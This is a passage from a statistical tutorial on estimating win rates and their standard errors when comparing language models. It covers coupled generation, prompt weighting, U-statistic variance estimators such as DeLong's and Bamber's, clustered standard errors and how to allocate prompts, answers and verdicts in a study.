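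Trials can get closer to the within-person comparison by matching similar patients. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) suggests that this should work when the pairs are perfectly matched and researchers know enough about each patient. The comparison is easier with language models because both can answer the same prompt, so a study can estimate the same-prompt win rate directly.

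### Models that share random numbers

Even on one prompt, each model's answer depends partly on chance, so we must again decide what to hold fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler uses random numbers to choose one. Two models normally use separate random numbers.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give both models the same random numbers. Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. In coupled generation, each token at each step receives the same random number in both models. Two models with identical probabilities therefore write identical answers, and similar models often choose the same tokens.

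The usual design estimates the chance that A's answer, generated with a set of random numbers u, beats B's answer, generated with an independent set u′. Coupled generation estimates the chance that A's answer beats B's when both are generated with u. As in Hand's paradox, the two designs can use the same sets of possible answers and differ only in how they pair them.

For average scores, pairing doesn't change the quantity being estimated, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, but it can reduce the noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling lowers the variance of the difference if the two models' scores are positively correlated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, coupling needed up to 40% fewer samples for the same precision.

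Win rates can change under coupling. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and that A gives the good one 60% of the time and B 40%. With separate random numbers, A wins outright 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and B wins 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The paper proves that under coupling, with a sampler like the one it uses, the weaker model never wins. The stronger model wins with a probability equal to the difference between the two models' chances of giving the good answer, here 20%, and the remaining 80% are ties.

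The paper counts only outright wins, so on its definition A's win rate falls from 36% to 20%. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 60% in both designs. The same convention matters for the paper's most striking example, in which coupling changes the ranking of three models on two equally common types of prompt:

| Model | Chance of a good answer, by type | Average chance | Outright wins, separate random numbers | Outright wins, coupled | Win rate with ties as half, either design |
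|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 40%, 100% | 70.0% | 15.45% | 5.25% | 50.4% |
| m₂ | 48%, 90% | 69.0% | 15.68% | 2.25% | 49.6% |
| m₃ | 50%, 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% | 50.0% |

When only outright wins count, m₃ ranks first and m₁ last with separate random numbers, but m₁ ranks first under coupling. With half credit for ties, both designs rank the models by their average chance of a good answer, so the reversal depends on giving ties no credit. Half credit removes the effect of coupling only when answers have two levels of quality. With three or more, as in the medical example, the win rate can still depend on the pairing.

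The researchers also tested six models from the Llama family: three of different sizes and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered 500 questions from real chatbot conversations ten times, with GPT-4o as the judge. Coupling generally lowered the share of outright wins, and the drop was statistically significant for models that were similar enough. When each model used its own random numbers, the original model won 38.6% of comparisons and its 8-bit compressed version won 38.3%, too close to rank one above the other. Under coupling they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. Extra ties explain at least part of the drop. Ties between those two models became 24% more frequent, and judging by the published averages, ties among all six rose from about 37% to 39% of comparisons.

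If the question is how often a fresh answer from A will beat a fresh answer from B, separate random numbers give the right target, because people who use two models don't get answers that share random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that coupling, or sharing random numbers, isolates the difference between the models, since neither can have better luck than the other. But the coupled win rate may depend on the sampler, and the paper leaves open how much. Its method also requires both models to use the same set of tokens. Models trained from the same base usually do, so coupling could suit comparisons of alignment methods, but the experiments did not compare different ways of fine-tuning one model.

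| Design | Target |
|---|---|
| Score all the answers, then compare them across prompts | Pooled win rate |
| Compare answers to the same prompt, written with separate random numbers | Same-prompt win rate, θ |
| Compare answers to the same prompt, written with shared random numbers | Coupled win rate |

### These prompts or prompts like them

The definition of θ does not specify whether the average covers only the N prompts in the benchmark or a population they came from. If we take the judge's scores in the three-prompt example as final, A's 67% win rate is exact for those prompts, but two wins out of three are very weak evidence about how A would do on others.

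Huang separates four cases for leaderboards, according to whether the entries and the tasks are fixed or sampled. For win rates, the two trained models take the place of the entries and the prompts take the place of the tasks:

| Models | Prompts | What the win rate describes | Chance to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | These two models on these prompts | None from models or prompts |
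| Fixed | Sampled | These two models on prompts of this kind | Which prompts the study drew |
| Sampled | Fixed | Models that the two methods would produce, on these prompts | Which models training happened to produce |
| Sampled | Sampled | Models that the two methods would produce, on prompts of this kind | Both |

Even in the first case, the models might write different answers next time and the judge might give different verdicts. An interval can cover that variation, but the researchers should say so if it does. The last two cases matter for claims about an alignment method in general, rather than the one model it produced. A study that trains only one model with each method has no direct evidence of how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

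*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions in general "generalized accuracy". According to the paper, the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the question scores, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

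NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, and demonstrates it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This model can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to each table problem were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. Adding new table problems would therefore support a claim about table problems in general more than repeating the same ones would.

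The wording of a prompt can also count as sampled. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats both test items and prompt wordings as random, so that results apply to other items and wordings that could have been drawn. Messing treats the models as fixed because researchers usually choose judge models deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of them. It would also be reasonable to treat the judge models as random in the same study, if the aim were to learn whether the result would hold with a different judge.

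### How much each prompt counts

The same-prompt win rate gives every prompt equal weight. If prompts have different numbers of comparisons, simply averaging all the verdicts gives more weight to the prompts with more of them. Both are cases of a weighted win rate,

θ_w = (w_1θ_1 + w_2θ_2 + … + w_Nθ_N) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N)

where w_i is 1 for equal weights, or the number of comparisons on prompt i when every verdict counts equally. The two agree when every prompt has the same number of comparisons, as in the 500-prompt study. They also agree when the number of comparisons is unrelated to A's win rate. Otherwise they can point in opposite directions. Suppose A wins 40% of comparisons on each of 400 everyday prompts, which have four verdicts each, and 60% on each of 100 coding prompts, which have 36 each. A's win rate is 44% with equal weight per prompt and 54% with equal weight per verdict.

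Statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. Liu and Harrar illustrate it with dental studies, where each patient is a cluster of teeth. Patients with poor oral health tend to have fewer teeth, so an average over teeth underweights them. In one of their theoretical examples, where clusters contain either two or seven observations, the probability of superiority is 0.75 if every cluster counts equally and 0.40 if every observation does.

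In *Who's Winning?*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026) construct a similar reversal for trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. Their example has four equally common kinds of cluster, with 1,000, 200, 20 and 20 people. The treatment raises the share of people with the best outcome in the two larger kinds and lowers it in the two smaller kinds. With half credit for ties, the probability that a treated person does better than an untreated one is 63% if every pair of people counts equally, but 48% if every pair of clusters does. Both trial examples compare people in different clusters, so they are closer to pooled win rates than to same-prompt ones, but the weights have the same effect.

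Huang found that weighting also changes exact summaries of leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, 16.7% of all pairs of entries scored within five percentage points of each other. When Huang left out pairs with the same model name and gave each remaining pair of model names equal weight, the figure fell to 12.0%.

In win-rate studies, the number of comparisons per prompt can depend on the results. Suppose researchers discard answers that are cut off or that the judge can't read. If one model produces more of these on hard prompts, those prompts have fewer comparisons and count for less in an average over verdicts. Dropping ties has a similar effect, because prompts on which the models are hard to tell apart lose most of their verdicts. Averaging within each prompt first keeps the prompts equally weighted, provided each has at least one comparison left.

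Lee and colleagues recommend choosing weights according to the question, for example weighting people equally to study mortality and clusters equally to study doctors' prescribing habits. For language models, Zhang and Ranganath's condition suggests weighting each prompt in proportion to how often it occurs. If a benchmark samples its prompts at random from real use, equal weights already meet this condition. If it collects 100 prompts in each of five categories, equal weights give the win rate for an even mix of categories, and a claim about typical use needs weights that match how often people make each kind of request.

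## The variance of a win rate on a single prompt

If two models answered the same prompt again, the prompt-level win rate W_i would be somewhat higher or lower. For a fixed prompt, the true win rate θ_i is constant, and W_i varies only because the models can write different answers each time. We assume for now that the models write their answers independently and that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

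W_i is a two-sample U-statistic, which means it averages a function, here the verdict h(a, b), over all pairs made of one item from each of two samples. Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) named these averages and derived their variance for a single sample, and the same method works for two samples.

### Counting which verdicts share an answer

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. A grid of m × n verdicts has (mn)² such pairs, and each pair's covariance depends only on which answers the two verdicts share.

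| Answers the two verdicts share | Covariance | Number of ordered pairs | Number if m = 3, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (a verdict paired with itself) | ζ_AB | mn | 12 |
| A's answer only | ζ_A | mn(n − 1) | 36 |
| B's answer only | ζ_B | mn(m − 1) | 24 |
| Neither | 0 | mn(m − 1)(n − 1) | 72 |

The last row has a zero because, on one fixed prompt, a₁ beating b₁ doesn't change the probability that a₂ beats b₂. In the earlier sonnet example, a₁'s win was a reason to expect a₂ to beat b₂ because θ_i was unknown and varied from prompt to prompt.

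W_i is the sum of the verdicts divided by mn, so its variance is the total of the covariances divided by (mn)²:

Var(W_i) = [ζ_AB + (n − 1)ζ_A + (m − 1)ζ_B] / (mn)

If all the verdicts were independent, only ζ_AB/(mn) would remain. The other two terms come from using each answer more than once.

Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, derive the formula by the same count. They credit van Dantzig (1951) with the version for scores without ties and Bamber (1975) with the version that allows ties. With ties, the variance of a single verdict, ζ_AB, equals θ_i(1 − θ_i) minus a quarter of the probability of a tie.

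Two evenly matched models give a useful benchmark. Suppose the judge's scores for both follow the same distribution, without ties. An answer's chance of winning is then the share of that distribution lying below it. This share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, which is the value of both ζ_A and ζ_B. A single verdict has variance 1/4. The formula becomes

Var(W_i) = (m + n + 1) / (12mn)

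With four answers per model, the variance of the win rate is 9/192, or 0.047, and the standard error is 0.217. With sixteen independent verdicts, the standard error would be 0.125. The 16 actual verdicts give the same precision as about 5.3 independent ones, and the 64 verdicts from eight answers per model give the same precision as about 11.3.

### Hoeffding's decomposition

The formula is easier to interpret after splitting each verdict into parts. Statisticians call this split Hoeffding's decomposition. According to Fisher and van Zwet, in *Wassily Hoeffding*, a memoir of his life, he introduced it in an unpublished paper of 1961, 13 years after his work on the variance. For a single verdict it reads

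h(a, b) = θ_i + effect of a + effect of b + remainder

The effect of a is its chance of beating a fresh answer from B, minus θ_i. The effect of b is A's chance of beating b, minus θ_i, so a poor answer from B has a positive effect. The remainder is the outcome of the pairing, 1 if a wins and 0 if it loses, minus the sum of θ_i and the two effects. Suppose θ_i is 0.6, a would beat 80% of B's answers, and A would beat b half the time. The effects are then 0.2 and −0.1, and their sum with θ_i is 0.7. The remainder is 0.3 if a wins and −0.7 if it loses.

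The parts are uncorrelated with one another, and for any fixed answer the remainder averages zero over the opponents it could meet. Two verdicts that share only A's answer therefore have only the effect of that answer in common, so ζ_A is the variance of the effects of A's answers. In the same way, ζ_B is the variance of the effects of B's answers. Write ζ_R for the variance of the remainder, which is ζ_AB − ζ_A − ζ_B. Substituting this into the formula gives

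Var(W_i) = ζ_A/m + ζ_B/n + ζ_R/(mn)

Extra verdicts on the same answers can reduce only the last term, so reducing the first two requires more answers from the models. The table shows this for the evenly matched models, where ζ_A, ζ_B and ζ_R are all 1/12.

| Answers per model | Opponents each answer meets | Verdicts | Standard error of W_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.228 |
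| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.177 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 0.149 |

Going from 4 verdicts to 16 on the same eight answers lowers the standard error by 13%. Even if the remainder were zero, the standard error would be 0.204. Eight verdicts on eight separate pairs of answers give a lower standard error than 16 verdicts on four answers per model.

Comparing every pair is still worthwhile when producing an answer takes more resources than producing a verdict. Hanley and McNeil make the same point about radiology. Their reader rated 109 scans, which gave a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. The reader would have needed about 100 pairs with no scans in common, or 200 scans, to reach the same precision.

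How much the full grid helps depends on the size of the remainder. If every answer is simply good or bad, and two answers of the same quality tie, then W_i depends only on how many good answers each model wrote. The remainder is then zero, and the 16 verdicts are no more precise than four verdicts on separate pairs. They are never less precise, because a 4 × 4 grid can be divided into four sets of four verdicts with no answer appearing twice in the same set. Each set's average has variance ζ_AB/4, and averaging the four averages can't raise the variance. In general, the variance of W_i is at most θ_i(1 − θ_i) divided by the smaller of m and n, a limit that Brunner and Konietschke trace to Birnbaum and Klose.

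A simulation in Grendár (2025), *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, comes very close to that limit. Grendár drew 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions with the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 3. Nearly every value from the wide distribution lay above all the values from the narrow one or below all of them, so the million comparisons repeated about a thousand results. Over 10,000 repetitions, the share of wins had a standard deviation of 0.0155, close to the 0.0158 expected from a thousand independent comparisons and far above the 0.0005 expected from a million. Similarly, if one language model writes answers of very even quality and another's quality varies a lot, sampling more from the consistent model would barely reduce the uncertainty in the win rate.

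### Estimating the variance from the verdicts

The variances ζ_A, ζ_B and ζ_R are unknown, but the grid of verdicts contains information about all three. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) developed the most common estimate in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, to compare several diagnostic tests on the same patients. Their method also gives the covariance between two areas, which matters when two models face the same baseline. For a single area, it needs only each answer's average result, called its structural component. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, traces these components to a 1960 paper by Sen.

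Let S_A be the sample variance of the averages of A's m answers, calculated by adding up their squared distances from W_i and dividing by m − 1. Let S_B be the sample variance of the averages in B's n columns, with n − 1 as the divisor. The DeLong estimate is

S_A/m + S_B/n

Take a prompt on which a judge scores A's three answers 7, 5 and 3, and B's four answers 6, 4, 4 and 2. The verdicts are:

| | B: 6 | B: 4 | B: 4 | B: 2 | Average |
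|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| A: 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

A wins 8 of the 12 verdicts, so W_i is 0.667. The row averages differ from it by 0.333, 0.083 and −0.417. Their squares add up to 0.292, and dividing by 2 gives S_A = 0.146. The column averages differ from it by −0.333, 0, 0 and 0.333. Their squares add up to 0.222, and dividing by 3 gives S_B = 0.074. The estimated variance is

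0.146/3 + 0.074/4 = 0.0486 + 0.0185 = 0.0671

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.259. Treating the 12 verdicts as independent would give √(0.667 × 0.333/12) = 0.136, about half as much. Most of the estimated variance comes from A's side, partly because A has fewer answers and partly because their results are more uneven. If the researchers could afford one more answer, it would be better spent on A.

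### The remainder counted twice

The DeLong estimate is a little too large on average. An answer's row average comes from only n opponents, so besides the effect of the answer it contains the average of n remainders. This extra noise makes the row averages more spread out than the true effects. The expected value of S_A is ζ_A + ζ_R/n, and that of S_B is ζ_B + ζ_R/m. Dividing the first by m and the second by n gives

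expected DeLong estimate = ζ_A/m + ζ_B/n + 2ζ_R/(mn)

The true variance contains ζ_R/(mn) only once. To correct the estimate, we need an estimate of ζ_R as well, which comes from the part of each verdict that its row and column averages don't explain:

residual = verdict − row average − column average + W_i

For A's answer scored 5 against B's answer scored 6, the residual is 0 − 0.750 − 0.333 + 0.667 = −0.417. The squares of all 12 residuals add up to 0.833. Let S_R be that sum divided by (m − 1)(n − 1), which is 6 here, so S_R is 0.139. The corrected estimate is

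S_A/m + S_B/n − S_R/(mn) = 0.0671 − 0.139/12 = 0.0556

and the standard error falls from 0.259 to 0.236. Grendár proves that an algebraically equivalent estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true variance, for any m and n of at least 2.

Brunner and Konietschke derive the same estimate using ranks and show that it matches one Bamber published in 1975. They are surprised that so few statisticians know of Bamber's estimate and suggest that its complicated form may be the reason. They also say that the DeLong estimate may be biased in either direction when there are ties. But their own expression for the bias is ζ_R/(mn), which can't be negative because ζ_R is a variance, so the DeLong estimate is never too small on average.

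The correction matters when there are few answers because the remainder's term is divided by mn and the other two only by m or n. For evenly matched models with m answers each, the DeLong variance is too large by a factor of 1/(2m + 1):

| Answers per model | Excess in the DeLong variance | Excess in the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 11% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

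In the invented 4 × 4 grid from the start, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.232 to 0.217. For Hanley and McNeil's 109 brain scans, the reduction is only from 3.07 to 3.06 percentage points, so medical statisticians with a hundred or more patients can safely ignore the correction.

Four answers per model give only a rough idea of the spread on a single prompt, so a 5% bias in the standard error matters mainly when results are combined over hundreds of prompts. The random errors in the estimates then largely cancel, but the bias doesn't, because it has the same sign on every prompt. Brunner and Konietschke also tested the noise in simulations with ten observations per group, and the corrected estimate had the smallest average squared error of the three they compared in every case they tried.

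The square root of an unbiased but noisy variance estimate is, on average, below the true standard error. This probably helps to explain why, in Cleves's simulations, DeLong's and Bamber's methods both gave standard errors that were too low on average in small samples from well-separated groups. Cleves drew 5,000 pairs of samples for each of 100 combinations of sample size, distance between the groups and ratio of their spreads, and compared the average estimated standard error with the actual one. With more than about 25 or 30 observations per group, the methods differed little when scores were continuous.

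### Hanley and McNeil's formula

Hanley and McNeil use the same variance formula but write ζ_A and ζ_B as probabilities. Let Q₂ be the chance that one answer of A beats two fresh answers of B. If a particular answer has probability p of winning, it beats both with probability p², so Q₂ is the average of p² over A's answers. Subtracting the square of the average p leaves the variance of p, which is ζ_A:

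ζ_A = Q₂ − θ_i²

Similarly, ζ_B = Q₁ − θ_i², where Q₁ is the chance that two answers from A both beat the same answer from B. Without ties, ζ_AB is θ_i(1 − θ_i). In the 3 × 4 example, estimating Q₁ and Q₂ from the grid gives a standard error of 0.228.

They also offer a shortcut that needs only θ_i. If scores follow exponential distributions, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, then

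Q₁ = θ_i / (2 − θ_i) and Q₂ = 2θ_i² / (1 + θ_i)

The shortcut was meant mainly for planning, when researchers can guess how well a test will do but have no data yet. A study of language models could likewise use it to choose how many answers to sample. At θ_i = 0.5 the shortcut gives ζ_A = ζ_B = 1/12, the exact values for evenly matched models. In the worked example it gives 0.224.

| Method | Standard error in the 3 × 4 example |
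|---|---|
| Twelve verdicts treated as independent | 0.136 |
| Hanley and McNeil's shortcut | 0.224 |
| Hanley and McNeil's formula, with Q₁ and Q₂ from the grid | 0.228 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.236 |
| DeLong estimate | 0.259 |

The four methods that account for shared answers give results much closer to one another than to the first method's. Brunner and Konietschke still reject the shortcut for analysing data, because it may be inaccurate for scores with other distributions. It can also underestimate the standard error, even though Hanley and McNeil chose exponential scores partly because they gave slightly larger standard errors than the alternatives.

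Hanley and McNeil's formula also assumes that there are no ties, but judges who score answers on a short scale produce many. If two-thirds of the verdicts between evenly matched models are ties, a single verdict has a variance of about 0.083, but θ_i(1 − θ_i) gives 0.25. When Cleves grouped scores into four, six or eight categories, Hanley and McNeil's method consistently gave larger standard errors than the other two methods, and its standard errors were usually too large.

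The corrected estimate is also wrong if researchers compute it with a formula meant for untied scores. Brunner and Konietschke give an example with values of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 in one group and 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 in the other, where one of the 25 pairs is a tie. The correct estimate is 0.0004, but an older rank formula without the term for ties gives −0.000225, an impossible variance. Calculating the residuals from the verdicts avoids the problem, because each tie is already in the grid as 1/2.

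### Single answers, clean sweeps and circular verdicts

If model A writes only one answer, S_A can't be calculated, because it would require dividing by zero. More answers from B don't help, because the verdicts contain no information about how a different answer from A would have done. Using S_B/n alone would badly underestimate the variance. For evenly matched models with one answer from A and four from B, its expected value is 0.042, a third of the true variance of 0.125. Benchmarks like AlpacaEval, which use one answer from each model per prompt, therefore can't estimate the variance on any single prompt and must rely on the spread of results across prompts.

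When A wins every verdict on a prompt, all the row and column averages are 1. S_A, S_B and S_R are then all zero, and so is the estimated variance, even if A would have lost some verdicts with other answers. This can happen by luck. If two evenly matched models write four answers each and no scores tie, A's answers can fall among the eight ranks in 70 equally likely ways, and in two of them one model wins every verdict. In a study with 500 such prompts, about 14 would have an estimated variance of zero. A standard error of zero is useless for a claim about one prompt alone. But dropping these prompts or replacing their zeros with larger values would bias the average variance upwards, because the corrected estimate is unbiased only with the zeros included.

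The derivation assumes only that each verdict depends on the two answers compared, so the verdicts need not follow a single score. For example, a judge might prefer formal answers to chatty ones, chatty to terse, and terse to formal, and call two answers in the same style a tie. If both models use the three styles equally often, every answer has the same expected win rate of 50%, so ζ_A and ζ_B are zero and the remainder makes up the whole variance. Verdicts that share an answer are then uncorrelated, and each extra verdict reduces the variance as much as an independent one would. This is also the worst case for the DeLong estimate, which on average is twice the true variance.

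Circular verdicts can make the corrected estimate negative, though. Suppose a₁ beats b₁ and loses to b₂, while a₂ loses to b₁ and beats b₂. Every row and column average is 0.5, so S_A and S_B are zero, but S_R is 1 and the corrected estimate is −0.25. Brunner and Konietschke prove that their estimate is never negative, but only for verdicts based on ordered scores, and the verdicts of a judge who compares answers directly may not fit any such ordering. In a study with many prompts, researchers can leave the occasional negative value in the average, for the same reason they should keep the zeros. On a single prompt, the DeLong estimate is a reasonable fallback because it is never negative, although it is zero in this example.

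A judge that sometimes changes its verdict on the same pair doesn't invalidate the formulas either, provided the changes are independent across pairs, because the extra variation becomes part of the remainder. The assumption that the answers are independent matters more. Coupled generation violates it, because a₁ and b₁ come from the same random numbers. The verdict on that pair then has a different expected value from the verdict on a₁ and b₂, and the count of covariances no longer applies.

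## Standard errors when comparisons are clustered within prompts

Repeating a study with new prompts would change its win rate, W, for two reasons. The new prompts might suit A better or worse than the old ones, and the models might happen to write better or worse answers on each prompt. A standard error meant to apply to other prompts of the same kind has to cover both sources of variation.

### Two sources of variation

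We can split the win rate on a randomly drawn prompt into the true win rate on that prompt and the luck of the answers:

W_i = θ_i + (W_i − θ_i)

The first part, θ_i, varies from prompt to prompt, and its variance is the between-prompt variance, τ². The luck averages zero on every prompt, whatever θ_i is, so it is uncorrelated with θ_i and the two variances add. Luck matters more on some prompts than on others, so its variance for a randomly drawn prompt is the average of Var(W_i), the variance on a fixed prompt. If researchers draw the N prompts independently, averaging divides the total by N:

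Var(W) = [τ² + average Var(W_i)] / N

This formula seems to require estimates of τ² and of the three quantities in the single-prompt formula, ζ_A, ζ_B and ζ_AB. In fact it requires none of them. Researchers never observe θ_i. They observe W_i, which already includes the luck. Let S be the standard deviation of the N prompt-level win rates, calculated with N − 1 as the divisor. The expected value of S² is τ² + average Var(W_i), which is everything inside the brackets, so

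standard error of W = S / √N

A researcher who added a within-prompt variance to S² would count the luck of the answers twice.

The calculation only requires different prompts to be independent, so the verdicts on one prompt can depend on each other in any way. They can share answers or be circular, and the two models can use the same random numbers, in which case W estimates the coupled win rate.

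Miller was early to describe this approach for language models, in November 2024, borrowing clustered standard errors from the social sciences. The formula starts with the variance for independent scores. For every pair of scores in the same cluster, it then adds the product of their differences from the overall average. When the scores are verdicts clustered by prompt, with the same number for every prompt, the resulting standard error is nearly equal to S/√N, with a difference of 0.1% when N is 500.

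Miller's clusters were groups of related questions. Accounting for them raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Miller recommends treating repeated answers to a question the same way, by averaging each question's scores and then calculating the standard error from the averages.

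### The 500-prompt study

In the study with 500 prompts and four answers per model, A won 52% of the 8,000 verdicts. Suppose the 500 prompt-level win rates have a standard deviation of 0.275. The standard error is then

0.275 / √500 = 0.0123

or 1.23 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 49.6% to 54.4%, which includes 50%. The binomial formula gave a standard error of 0.56 points and an interval that excluded 50%. The study is therefore compatible with A having no advantage on prompts of this kind.

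A standard deviation of 0.275 could arise as follows. Suppose τ² is 0.04 and, averaged over the prompts, ζ_A and ζ_B are both 0.06 and ζ_AB is 0.21. The single-prompt formula gives

average Var(W_i) = (0.21 + 3 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.06) / 16 = 0.0356

Adding τ² gives 0.0756, whose square root is 0.275. The true win rate has a standard deviation, τ, of 20 percentage points across prompts, so A could easily have a true win rate of 72% on one prompt and 32% on another.

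Survey statisticians describe the cost of clustering by the design effect, which is the actual variance divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. Here it is about 4.8, so the 8,000 verdicts are worth about 1,650 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites Kish's formula for clusters of equal size:

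design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the average correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Each prompt has 16 verdicts, and ρ is about 0.26. Even this modest correlation makes the correct standard error more than twice the binomial one.

The binomial formula would be right if the study had one verdict per prompt. A single verdict on a randomly drawn prompt has variance τ² + ζ_AB, which is 0.25 here. Without ties, this sum equals θ(1 − θ) however much the prompts differ, because greater variance between prompts leaves less within them. The standard error of 0.56 points would therefore be correct for 8,000 separate prompts with one pair of answers each.

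### When the two parts must be separated

For a claim about the 500 prompts themselves, S/√N is too large, because only the luck of the answers counts:

standard error for these prompts = √(average Var(W_i) / N) = √(0.0356 / 500) = 0.0084

or 0.84 points. To estimate it, researchers calculate the corrected variance estimate on each prompt and average the results. The interval runs from 50.3% to 53.7%, so A has a clear lead on these exact prompts, although its lead on prompts like them remains in doubt.

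Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from choosing questions "data noise" and the variation from generating answers "prediction noise". Wang argues that prediction noise alone is the right measure only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or an attempt on specific open problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure an underlying ability, so Wang criticises the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise.

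Some researchers measure prediction noise by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the spread of the overall scores. This wastes information, because it reduces five runs to five numbers. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions, each with an even chance of success. The variance estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on the spread of results on each question.

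Researchers also need to separate the two parts if they want to know how much A's advantage depends on the prompt. The estimate is

τ² = S² − average corrected estimate of Var(W_i)

which in the example is 0.0756 − 0.0356 = 0.04. The corrected estimate matters here. The DeLong estimate would on average be too large by 0.0056 on each prompt, and τ² would come out 14% too low.

With one answer per model, researchers can calculate S/√N but cannot separate its parts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe the problem for the success rate of a single model in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. Suppose researchers plan five runs on each of 880 coding tasks and want the average over all 4,400. If the five runs on every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact answer, but the researchers can't know that the runs would agree. Cheng, Du and colleagues prove that an interval with guaranteed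 95% coverage must sometimes stay wide even when the estimate is exact. For 880 tasks, the theorem's large-sample limit gives an average width of about one percentage point.

They propose running every task once and a random subset twice. The number of disagreements between the two runs then limits how far the estimate can be from the full average. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, 880 first runs and 220 repeats gave narrower intervals than 1,100 runs chosen at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. This should also help with win rates on fixed prompts, but each model needs at least two answers on the repeated prompts because both models' answers vary by chance.

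### Prompts, answers and verdicts

Third, researchers can use the decomposition to plan a study. The table compares designs under the same values of τ² and the ζs. In the second row, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the four pairs on a prompt share no answers.

| Prompts | Answers per model on each prompt | Verdicts per prompt | Total answers | Total verdicts | Standard error, points |
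|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.36 |
| 500 | 4 | 16 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1.23 |
| 500 | 8 | 64 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.11 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1.12 |
| 500 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.89 |

Comparing all 16 pairs per prompt instead of four separate ones lowers the standard error from 1.36 to 1.23 points. That is worth the 6,000 extra verdicts if the judge is cheap, but not if each verdict takes an expert over an hour, as in GDPval. Spreading 4,000 answers and 2,000 verdicts over 2,000 prompts instead of 500 gives a standard error of 1.12 points, which is lower than comparing all 16 pairs on 500 prompts and takes a quarter of the verdicts.

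More answers to the same 500 prompts can't reduce the standard error below 0.89 points, because they leave τ² unchanged. Doubling the answers to 8,000 and quadrupling the verdicts to 32,000 only reduces it to 1.06 points.

One pair per prompt is not quite the best use of 4,000 answers, however. Let each model write k answers to a prompt, so that 2,000 answers per model cover 2,000/k prompts, and let the judge compare every pair. The variance is then

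Var(W) = [kτ² + ζ_A + ζ_B + ζ_R/k] / 2,000

where ζ_R is the variance of the remainder, the part of a verdict that depends on the pairing. It equals 0.21 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.09. The terms ζ_A and ζ_B don't depend on k, because the total number of answers is fixed. A larger k means fewer prompts, which raises the first term, but more pairings per answer, which lowers the last. The minimum is at k = √(ζ_R/τ²) = 1.5, so one and two answers per model are almost equally good. Two has the advantage that researchers can also estimate τ² and make a claim about the exact prompts.

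That calculation leaves out the cost of new prompts, which may be zero for prompts from a chat log but not for clinical cases written by a doctor. If one prompt costs as much as ten answers from each model and verdicts cost nothing, then with the same variances, six answers per model is the best choice.

The best plan also depends on which source of variation is larger. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in question-by-question comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Averaging each question's results over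 five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio of the difference between the runs to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5.

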